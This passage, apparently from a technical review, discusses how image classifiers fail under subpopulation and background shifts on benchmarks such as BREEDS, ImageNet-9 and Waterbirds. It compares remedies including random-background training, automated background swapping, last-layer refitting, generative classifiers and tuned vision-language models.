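It is unclear how much BREEDS results matter outside the benchmark. In an early version of their paper on WILDS, a collection of shifts from real applications, Koh and colleagues listed BREEDS among datasets whose shifts are "more extreme than one might typically encounter". They accepted that such datasets help in developing methods, but argued that success on them is not enough to show that a method will work on real shifts. As one example of an unrealistic test, they described a pedestrian detector trained only on daytime photographs and tested at night, since any sensible developer would collect both. Similarly, few people building an animal classifier would collect photographs of only two species of bear. In the later conference version, they cited a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently harmed it on satellite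 images.

Santurkar and colleagues argue for controlled shifts because real ones are hard to interpret. When researchers collect a new test set, they may also change the cameras, the photographers or the way they select images, and then they can't tell which change lowered accuracy. Even trying to copy an existing dataset closely can introduce a statistical bias. In BREEDS, both domains come from the same collection, and the researchers know exactly which kinds are missing from training. Santurkar and colleagues also argue that training data never captures the full variety of the world, so networks in use will eventually encounter unseen kinds.

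BREEDS is a good way to compare training methods under a known shift, but its accuracy drops are a poor forecast of what will happen in use. Other experiments by Su and colleagues suggest that the size of the drop depends partly on how many kinds per class a network sees in training. They trained networks to sort wildlife photographs into 25 orders, using 3,427 species, and tested them on as many new species. Accuracy fell by only 7 to 13 points. That dataset differs from BREEDS in other ways, but a more controlled experiment gave a similar result. Using 25 broad ImageNet classes, they kept the number of training photographs per class fixed and raised the number of kinds in each class from one to four. Accuracy on unseen kinds rose from 26.1% to 45.8%, while accuracy on familiar kinds rose only from 79.8% to 85.8%. Much of the drop on Living-17 may therefore come from training on just two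 kinds per class.

### Why the target images are harder

Suppose a network trained on black bears and sloth bears labels a polar bear "dog". It may rely on spurious correlations with dark fur or forest backgrounds, which were good evidence of a bear in the source photographs but are misleading here. Or it may never have learned the features of build and head shape that would identify a polar bear. Either problem can lower accuracy, so a drop in accuracy doesn't distinguish them.

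Yang and colleagues list Living-17 only under attribute generalisation. Because the dataset has no attribute labels, that category describes how BREEDS was designed and does not measure which features networks use.

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) took networks trained on source data and retrained one block of layers at a time on a small amount of labelled target data. Retraining a middle block worked best for Living-17 and Entity-30. Retraining the last layer worked best for Waterbirds, where the problem is a spurious link between bird and background. Because the last layer only combines features that earlier layers have computed, these results are indirect evidence that the features themselves need to change on BREEDS. Some useful features must already be there, though, since Santurkar and colleagues recovered much of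 the lost accuracy by retraining only the last layer.

There is also evidence that at least part of the drop in accuracy comes from how standard networks learn, rather than from a lack of information in the source photographs. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tested classifiers that learn what images of each class look like, instead of learning only to tell the classes apart. Trained from scratch on the same source data, they had higher target accuracy than standard networks with equal source accuracy. The advantage was much larger on Entity-30 than on Living-17.

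Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general collection, could in principle help to separate the two explanations. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, argue that it helps networks cope with things absent from their later training data, but does not correct biases in that data. They prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input by a set of weights. If all the training inputs lie in a subspace $W$ (a limited set of directions of variation), then training from starting weights $w_{init}$ ends at

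$$\hat w = w^* + \text{proj}_{W^\perp} w_{init}$$

The first term, $w^*$, depends only on the training data. The second is the part of the starting weights that lies outside the directions found in that data, and training doesn't change it. Better starting weights can therefore change the predictions only for inputs that lie at least partly outside those directions.

Experiments on altered ImageNet photographs followed the same pattern. Pretrained networks did better than networks trained from scratch when the test images were upside down or had a tint that was missing from training. They had almost no advantage when tint was correlated with class in training but not in the test. If pretraining also helped on BREEDS, that would suggest that networks trained from scratch lack something they need to recognize unseen kinds.

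### When pretraining includes the target kinds

This test runs into a problem on BREEDS because every subclass comes from the 1,000-class ImageNet. A network pretrained on all of ImageNet has already trained on photographs of brown bears and polar bears, labeled by species. If it is then retrained on black bears and sloth bears, the other two species are still familiar to it, even though the test photographs are held back. Lee and colleagues started from a network like this in their BREEDS experiments, so their result may not apply to networks that have never trained on the target kinds.

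Pretraining without labels reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet photographs without labels and trained it on the source classes. The network scored 97.1% on Living-17's source images and 77.8% on its target images, compared with 92.4% and 58.2% for Santurkar and colleagues' network trained from scratch. Some of the improvement may come from better general features and some from earlier exposure to the target animals, but these scores don't separate the two effects.

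Su and colleagues avoided the overlap by taking their unseen kinds from a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, using only kinds missing from the 1,000-class version. They then compared a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with one pretrained on the 1,000 classes. Accuracy on unseen kinds fell by 30.3 points for the network trained from scratch and 28.0 for the pretrained one, so pretraining made little difference when the kinds were new to both networks. The pretrained network's confidence fell more, by 14.5 points compared with 11.2.

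The researchers tested a single architecture and kept its pretrained features fixed. Pretraining on a much larger and more varied collection might help more, but a collection gathered from the web would probably also include the unseen kinds, such as polar bears.

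## What reduces the two failures

Training on images with random backgrounds almost eliminates a network's reliance on backgrounds. No method works as well against subpopulation shift unless the network has already learned from some photographs of the new subpopulations.

### Training on random backgrounds

The direct way to stop a network from relying on backgrounds is to make them uninformative during training. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Mixed-Rand images, which show each object on a background from a random class. This almost eliminated the background gap, the difference in accuracy between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. They also trained ResNet-50s on the other versions of the dataset, and comparing the results helps explain why random backgrounds work and what their drawbacks are.

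| Training images | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 20.2 |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 23.0 |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | −0.2 |
| Only-FG (black background) | 54.6% | 47.6% | 35.9% | 11.8 |
| Mixed-Next | 52.3% | 48.5% | 53.3% | −4.8 |
| IN-9L (larger set of originals) | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |

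Training on Mixed-Rand lowered accuracy on the original photographs by 12.7 points. Most of this drop probably came from training on rough composites. The network trained on Mixed-Same, which also consists of cut-and-paste images but with backgrounds that match the class, lost 10.9 points. Only about two points therefore seem to come from losing the information in the background. Cleaner cut-outs might recover much of the lost accuracy.

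The training backgrounds have to be random. A network trained on black backgrounds never has to pick an object out of a scene, and it did badly on every version that had scenery. In Mixed-Next, the background always comes from the next class in a fixed order, so it still predicts the label. The network trained on it learned that rule and scored 8.2% on backgrounds alone, below the 11% expected from guessing. Xiao and colleagues intended these versions mainly for measurement, but training on them is also a convenient way to vary how much a network relies on scenery. You fine-tuned 48 of the 72 models in the DECAF audit on four of the versions for this purpose.

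Other changes to training did less. Training on finer classes helped slightly but somewhat reduced accuracy on the original images. Adversarial training, which makes networks resist tiny deliberate changes to an image, did not help. The evidence on more data is mixed. The gap barely changed when the researchers varied the size of one training set sixteenfold, but it is 5.9 points smaller for IN-9L than for the basic set. Those two sets also differ in which photographs they include, since IN-9L doesn't require bounding boxes.

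Pretraining on all of ImageNet came closest to Mixed-Rand training, for reasons that remain unclear. Photographs from the other 630 classes may help, but Xiao and colleagues did not test this.

A network with a larger gap can still be more accurate on misleading backgrounds. The IN-9L network has a gap of 14.3 points, but it scored 75.6% on the Mixed-Rand test, compared with 71.5% for the network trained on Mixed-Rand. The IN-9L network had far more training photographs, many of which lacked the bounding box needed to cut out an object.

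### Swapping backgrounds automatically

In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) remove the need for bounding boxes. They mark by hand which squares of a grid contain the object in a few hundred training images, then train a secondary network to mark the remaining images. An inpainting network fills the hole that each object leaves. During training, they resize, shift and rotate each object and paste it onto a background from a randomly chosen class.

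They tested background swapping on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water scenes, starting from a pretrained ResNet-50. In a harder version, they removed all 240 training images in which the bird and background didn't match. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was then 33.4% with ordinary training and 92.2% with background swapping. Group DRO, which concentrates training on whichever combination has the highest loss, fell from 82.2% with the 240 images to 27.6% without them. Background swapping creates the mismatched images that Group DRO needs to have in the training set already.

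The gains were less consistent on Spawrious, a set of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.3% to 64.3% on one of its hardest tests but stayed at about 89% on the easiest. Including some background in the object's outline did little harm, but cutting off parts of the object lowered accuracy sharply. How the holes were filled mattered less, and using the image's average colour lowered accuracy by only about two points.

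Overall accuracy did not fall on Waterbirds or Spawrious. This seems better than the result for Mixed-Rand training, which lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs with their usual backgrounds, but neither dataset tests such photographs. Every Waterbirds test image is a composite, and the Spawrious tests use backgrounds chosen to break the training pattern.

### Making other features unreliable

Swapping backgrounds works when the developer already knows which feature to disable, but nobody knows in advance which features will fail on an unseen breed of dog. Santurkar and colleagues therefore tried four general methods on BREEDS, each of which makes some features less useful during training, hoping the network would learn others that carry over better.

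Adversarial training replaces the usual loss with a worst-case one:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta; x_i + \delta, y_i)$$

For each photograph $x_i$, an algorithm searches for a change $\delta$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that raises the loss as much as possible. The model is then trained to lower the loss on the altered photograph. This makes faint patterns unreliable, because a small change can erase or reverse them. The other three methods are simpler. Random erasing hides a block covering 2% to 33% of the image half of the time. Gaussian noise adds random variation to every pixel. Stylised training uses photographs with altered textures, so that shape predicts the class better than texture does.

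The BREEDS paper plots relative accuracy, the share of source accuracy that a network keeps on the target subpopulations. Dividing ResNet-50's raw target accuracy by its raw source accuracy gives the exact values for that network.

| Task | Ordinary training | Adversarial, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | Adversarial, $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 68.3% | 70.1% | 68.2% |
| Entity-30 | 57.3% | 58.0% | 58.9% |
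| Living-17 | 63.0% | 61.6% | 61.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 47.5% | 48.3% | 48.4% |

The largest gains in the ratio of target to source accuracy are between one and two points, and adversarial training lowered the ratio on Living-17. For the smaller ResNet-18, no task gained more than a point. The target accuracies have margins of error of about 1.2 to 2.4 points, so some of the differences may be noise. Part of the improvement also comes from lower source accuracy. On Entity-30, for example, adversarial training with $\varepsilon = 1$ lowered source accuracy by 2.6 points and left target accuracy almost unchanged.

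Random erasing barely reduced source accuracy and changed relative accuracy by between −0.9 and +1.4 points. Gaussian noise and stylised training reduced relative accuracy on all four tasks. On Living-17, noise lowered a ResNet-18's source accuracy from 92.0% to 80.1% and its target accuracy from 58.2% to 46.2%. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that texture may be an important feature in these tasks, which makes sense for fur and scales. They did not thoroughly tune the strength of each method, and they expected weaker noise to do about as well as adversarial training.

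### Refitting the last layer

A much larger gain came from changing only the last layer of the network. This layer turns the features computed by the earlier layers, $h(x)$, into one score for each superclass:

$$s(x) = W h(x) + b$$

Santurkar and colleagues kept $h$ fixed and refitted $W$ and $b$ on labelled training photographs of the target kinds. For a ResNet-50, $h(x)$ is a list of 2,048 numbers. On Living-17, $W$ and $b$ together contain 34,833 of the network's more than 23 million parameters.

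| Task | Target accuracy before | After refitting | After refitting an adversarially trained network ($\varepsilon = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 62.5% | 79.3% | 80.1% |
| Entity-30 | 51.2% | 77.6% | 78.9% |
| Living-17 | 58.2% | 86.0% | 87.2% |
| Non-living-26 | 41.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |

So a network trained only on black bears and sloth bears already computes many of the features needed to separate polar bears from the other 16 superclasses. Its original last layer combined those features in a way that suited the bears it was trained on. Refitting that layer also raised target accuracy on the harder splits to about the same level as on the easier ones.

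This doesn't prove that the network had learned what bears have in common. Refitting can use any feature that separates the target classes, and once there are polar bears in the training data, ice is good evidence of a bear. Networks trained entirely on the target photographs did better, so the features were also incomplete. The figures may be slightly too high, since the researchers tried 13 learning rates (settings for the size of each training step) and kept the one with the best test accuracy.

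Last-layer retraining needs target data because the source photographs don't show which features will carry over. The existing weights already fit those photographs well, so refitting on them would change little. But once a developer has labelled polar bears to refit on, polar bears are no longer an unseen subpopulation. The method can therefore repair a gap with little compute, but only after someone has noticed the gap and collected examples to fill it.

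### Learning what each class looks like

Generative classifiers need no target data. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, $p(y \mid x)$. A generative one learns how probable an image is for each class, $p(x \mid y)$, and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\, p(y)$$

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* uses diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. To classify a photograph, the classifier adds random noise to it and has the model predict that noise once for each possible class. It then picks the class with the smallest average prediction error.

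The argument for this method is that a generative model keeps learning after it finds a shortcut. If grass is enough to classify most cows correctly, an ordinary network's loss on those photographs soon approaches zero, so they provide little further training signal for learning about the animal. A generative model has to represent the whole picture, so its loss stays high until it has learned the cow as well. In the researchers' test on a dataset of online comments, the ordinary model's training signal faded quickly on the examples where the shortcut worked, while the generative model's did not.

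Besides their advantage on BREEDS, generative classifiers did better under shift on all five datasets in the study's main comparison. On Waterbirds, with every network trained from scratch, they raised worst-group accuracy from 32.2% to 79.4% and average accuracy on familiar data from 88.8% to 96.8%. On tissue images from a hospital not included in training, they raised accuracy from 78.3% to 90.8%. On the comment dataset, worst-group accuracy rose by 8.1 points, but average accuracy fell by 10.8.

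Pretraining might achieve much of the same gain on Waterbirds. Roder and Schweighofer got 74.9% accuracy on the worst group with an ordinary ResNet-50 that started from pretrained parameters, although the two studies' setups differ. Generative classifiers are also slow because they run a large network several times for every class, and the researchers call the amount of computation "impractically high".

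This advantage is not guaranteed. The study includes a simplified problem with one reliable feature, one spurious feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and 1,024 noise features. A simple generative method barely used the spurious feature after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to do the same. When the researchers made the reliable feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data. Generative classifiers seem to rely most on the features that vary least within a class, which helps only if those features are the reliable ones.

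### Tuning a model that has learned from the web

In *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, Wang, Liu and Kong (2025) tuned CLIP, a vision-language model pretrained on web images and their captions, on at most 16 labelled photographs per class, all from the source domain. CLIP can classify without this tuning by comparing a photograph with phrases such as "a photo of a bear".

Tuning for too long makes a model fit those few photographs and lose what it knew before. With no spare labelled photographs to show when to stop, Wang and colleagues retrieved captioned images from the web. They saved copies of the model during training and scored each one with

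$$\text{gF1} = \frac{2\,\Delta_{ID}\,\Delta_{RT}}{\Delta_{ID} + \Delta_{RT}}$$

Here $\Delta_{ID}$ is the copy's accuracy on the labelled photographs minus the lowest accuracy of any copy, and $\Delta_{RT}$ is the same quantity for the retrieved images. The score is high only when both are high, so it favours a copy that has learned the task without forgetting too much. The researchers also used the score to choose how many layers to tune. Their full method, VEST, also trains on retrieved images.

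| Method | Living-17 source | Living-17 target | Entity-30 source | Entity-30 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without tuning | 89.8% | 93.7% | 70.2% | 70.3% |
| Tuning the upper layers | 92.1% | 94.2% | 82.5% | 76.2% |
| VEST | 96.8% | 92.1% | 92.7% | 72.4% |

CLIP scored 93.7% on Living-17's target kinds before any tuning, but its web pretraining data almost certainly included those kinds. The researchers state that this data does not overlap with the ImageNet-related datasets, but that could at most mean that the individual test photographs were absent. These scores are therefore not evidence that CLIP can recognise kinds absent from its training data.

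Before it was tuned on the few source kinds, the model, already trained on many kinds, was no less accurate on the target kinds than on the source kinds. VEST raised accuracy by 22.5 points on Entity-30's source kinds but only 2.1 on its target kinds, and it lowered accuracy on Living-17's target kinds by 1.6 points. Tuning only the upper layers raised accuracy less on the source kinds but did better on the target kinds in both tasks.

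### Whether stronger models fix the problem

In 2020, more accurate ImageNet models were better at extracting information from backgrounds and were also less often misled by them. Among the five pretrained networks in Xiao and colleagues' main comparison, the least accurate on ImageNet (67.9%) scored 15.7% on backgrounds alone, and the most accurate (80.0%) scored 20.6%. Between the same two networks, accuracy on Mixed-Rand rose much more, from 56.1% to 77.6%, and the background gap narrowed from 13.6 to 7.8 points. The paper's abstract shortens this to the claim that more accurate models "tend to depend on backgrounds less", which omits that they also extract more information from backgrounds.

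The trend is also loose. EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-50 have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (77.2% and 77.6%), but their gaps are 11.9 and 6.0 points. Something other than overall accuracy must account for a difference that large.

More accurate networks also tended to keep a larger share of their accuracy on BREEDS. In the tests by Santurkar and colleagues, this is clearest when the other networks are compared with AlexNet, the oldest one they used. The three ResNets show little sign of a trend. On Living-17, the versions with 18, 34 and 50 layers kept 63.3%, 64.4% and 63.0% of their accuracy. Newer architectures trained from scratch in 2026 still lost more than 30 percentage points on that task.

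More recent vision-language encoders still rely on backgrounds. In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) used different methods to train three encoders of the same design on about 92 million captioned images. InfoNCE, the method behind CLIP, pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the others in the batch. SigLIP judges each image-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch. LeVLJEPA uses no mismatched pairs and learns to predict a numerical summary of the caption from the image, and of the image from the caption. The researchers then froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on its outputs for ImageNet-9's original photographs.

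| Encoder | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 96.0% | 89.4% | 77.3% | 12.1 |
| SigLIP | 96.4% | 89.4% | 78.4% | 11.1 |
| LeVLJEPA | 97.0% | 91.0% | 79.8% | 11.3 |

Kuhn and colleagues report that LeVLJEPA is the least sensitive to background changes, because its accuracy fell least between the originals and Mixed-Rand, but that drop also includes the damage from cutting and pasting. SigLIP has a slightly smaller background gap, though the difference of 0.2 points is about eight test images. LeVLJEPA's advantage is its accuracy, which was the highest on all three versions.

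All three gaps are about twice the 6.0 points of the ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet in 2020. But that network had learned to separate 1,000 classes, while these classifiers learned only the nine broad ones, from photographs whose backgrounds are good clues to the class. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the same nine-class photographs had a gap of 20.2 points, and web pretraining seems to have removed a little under half of that.

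Roder and Schweighofer also tested Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a 2025 multimodal model that takes images and text and reasons in words before answering. They told it to ignore the background, without training it on the task. On Waterbirds it scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% on its worst combination of bird and background. It did considerably worse without the instruction. CLIP scored 31.5% on its worst combination, but it did better than Qwen3-VL on the generated dogs of Spawrious, so neither model is consistently more robust.

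Some of Qwen3-VL's errors on Waterbirds may come from the dataset's mislabelling of some landbirds, not from the backgrounds. A trained classifier can learn the wrong labels, but a model that answers from general knowledge is marked wrong when it classifies these birds correctly. Qwen3-VL is also well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so its score is weak evidence of how they would do.
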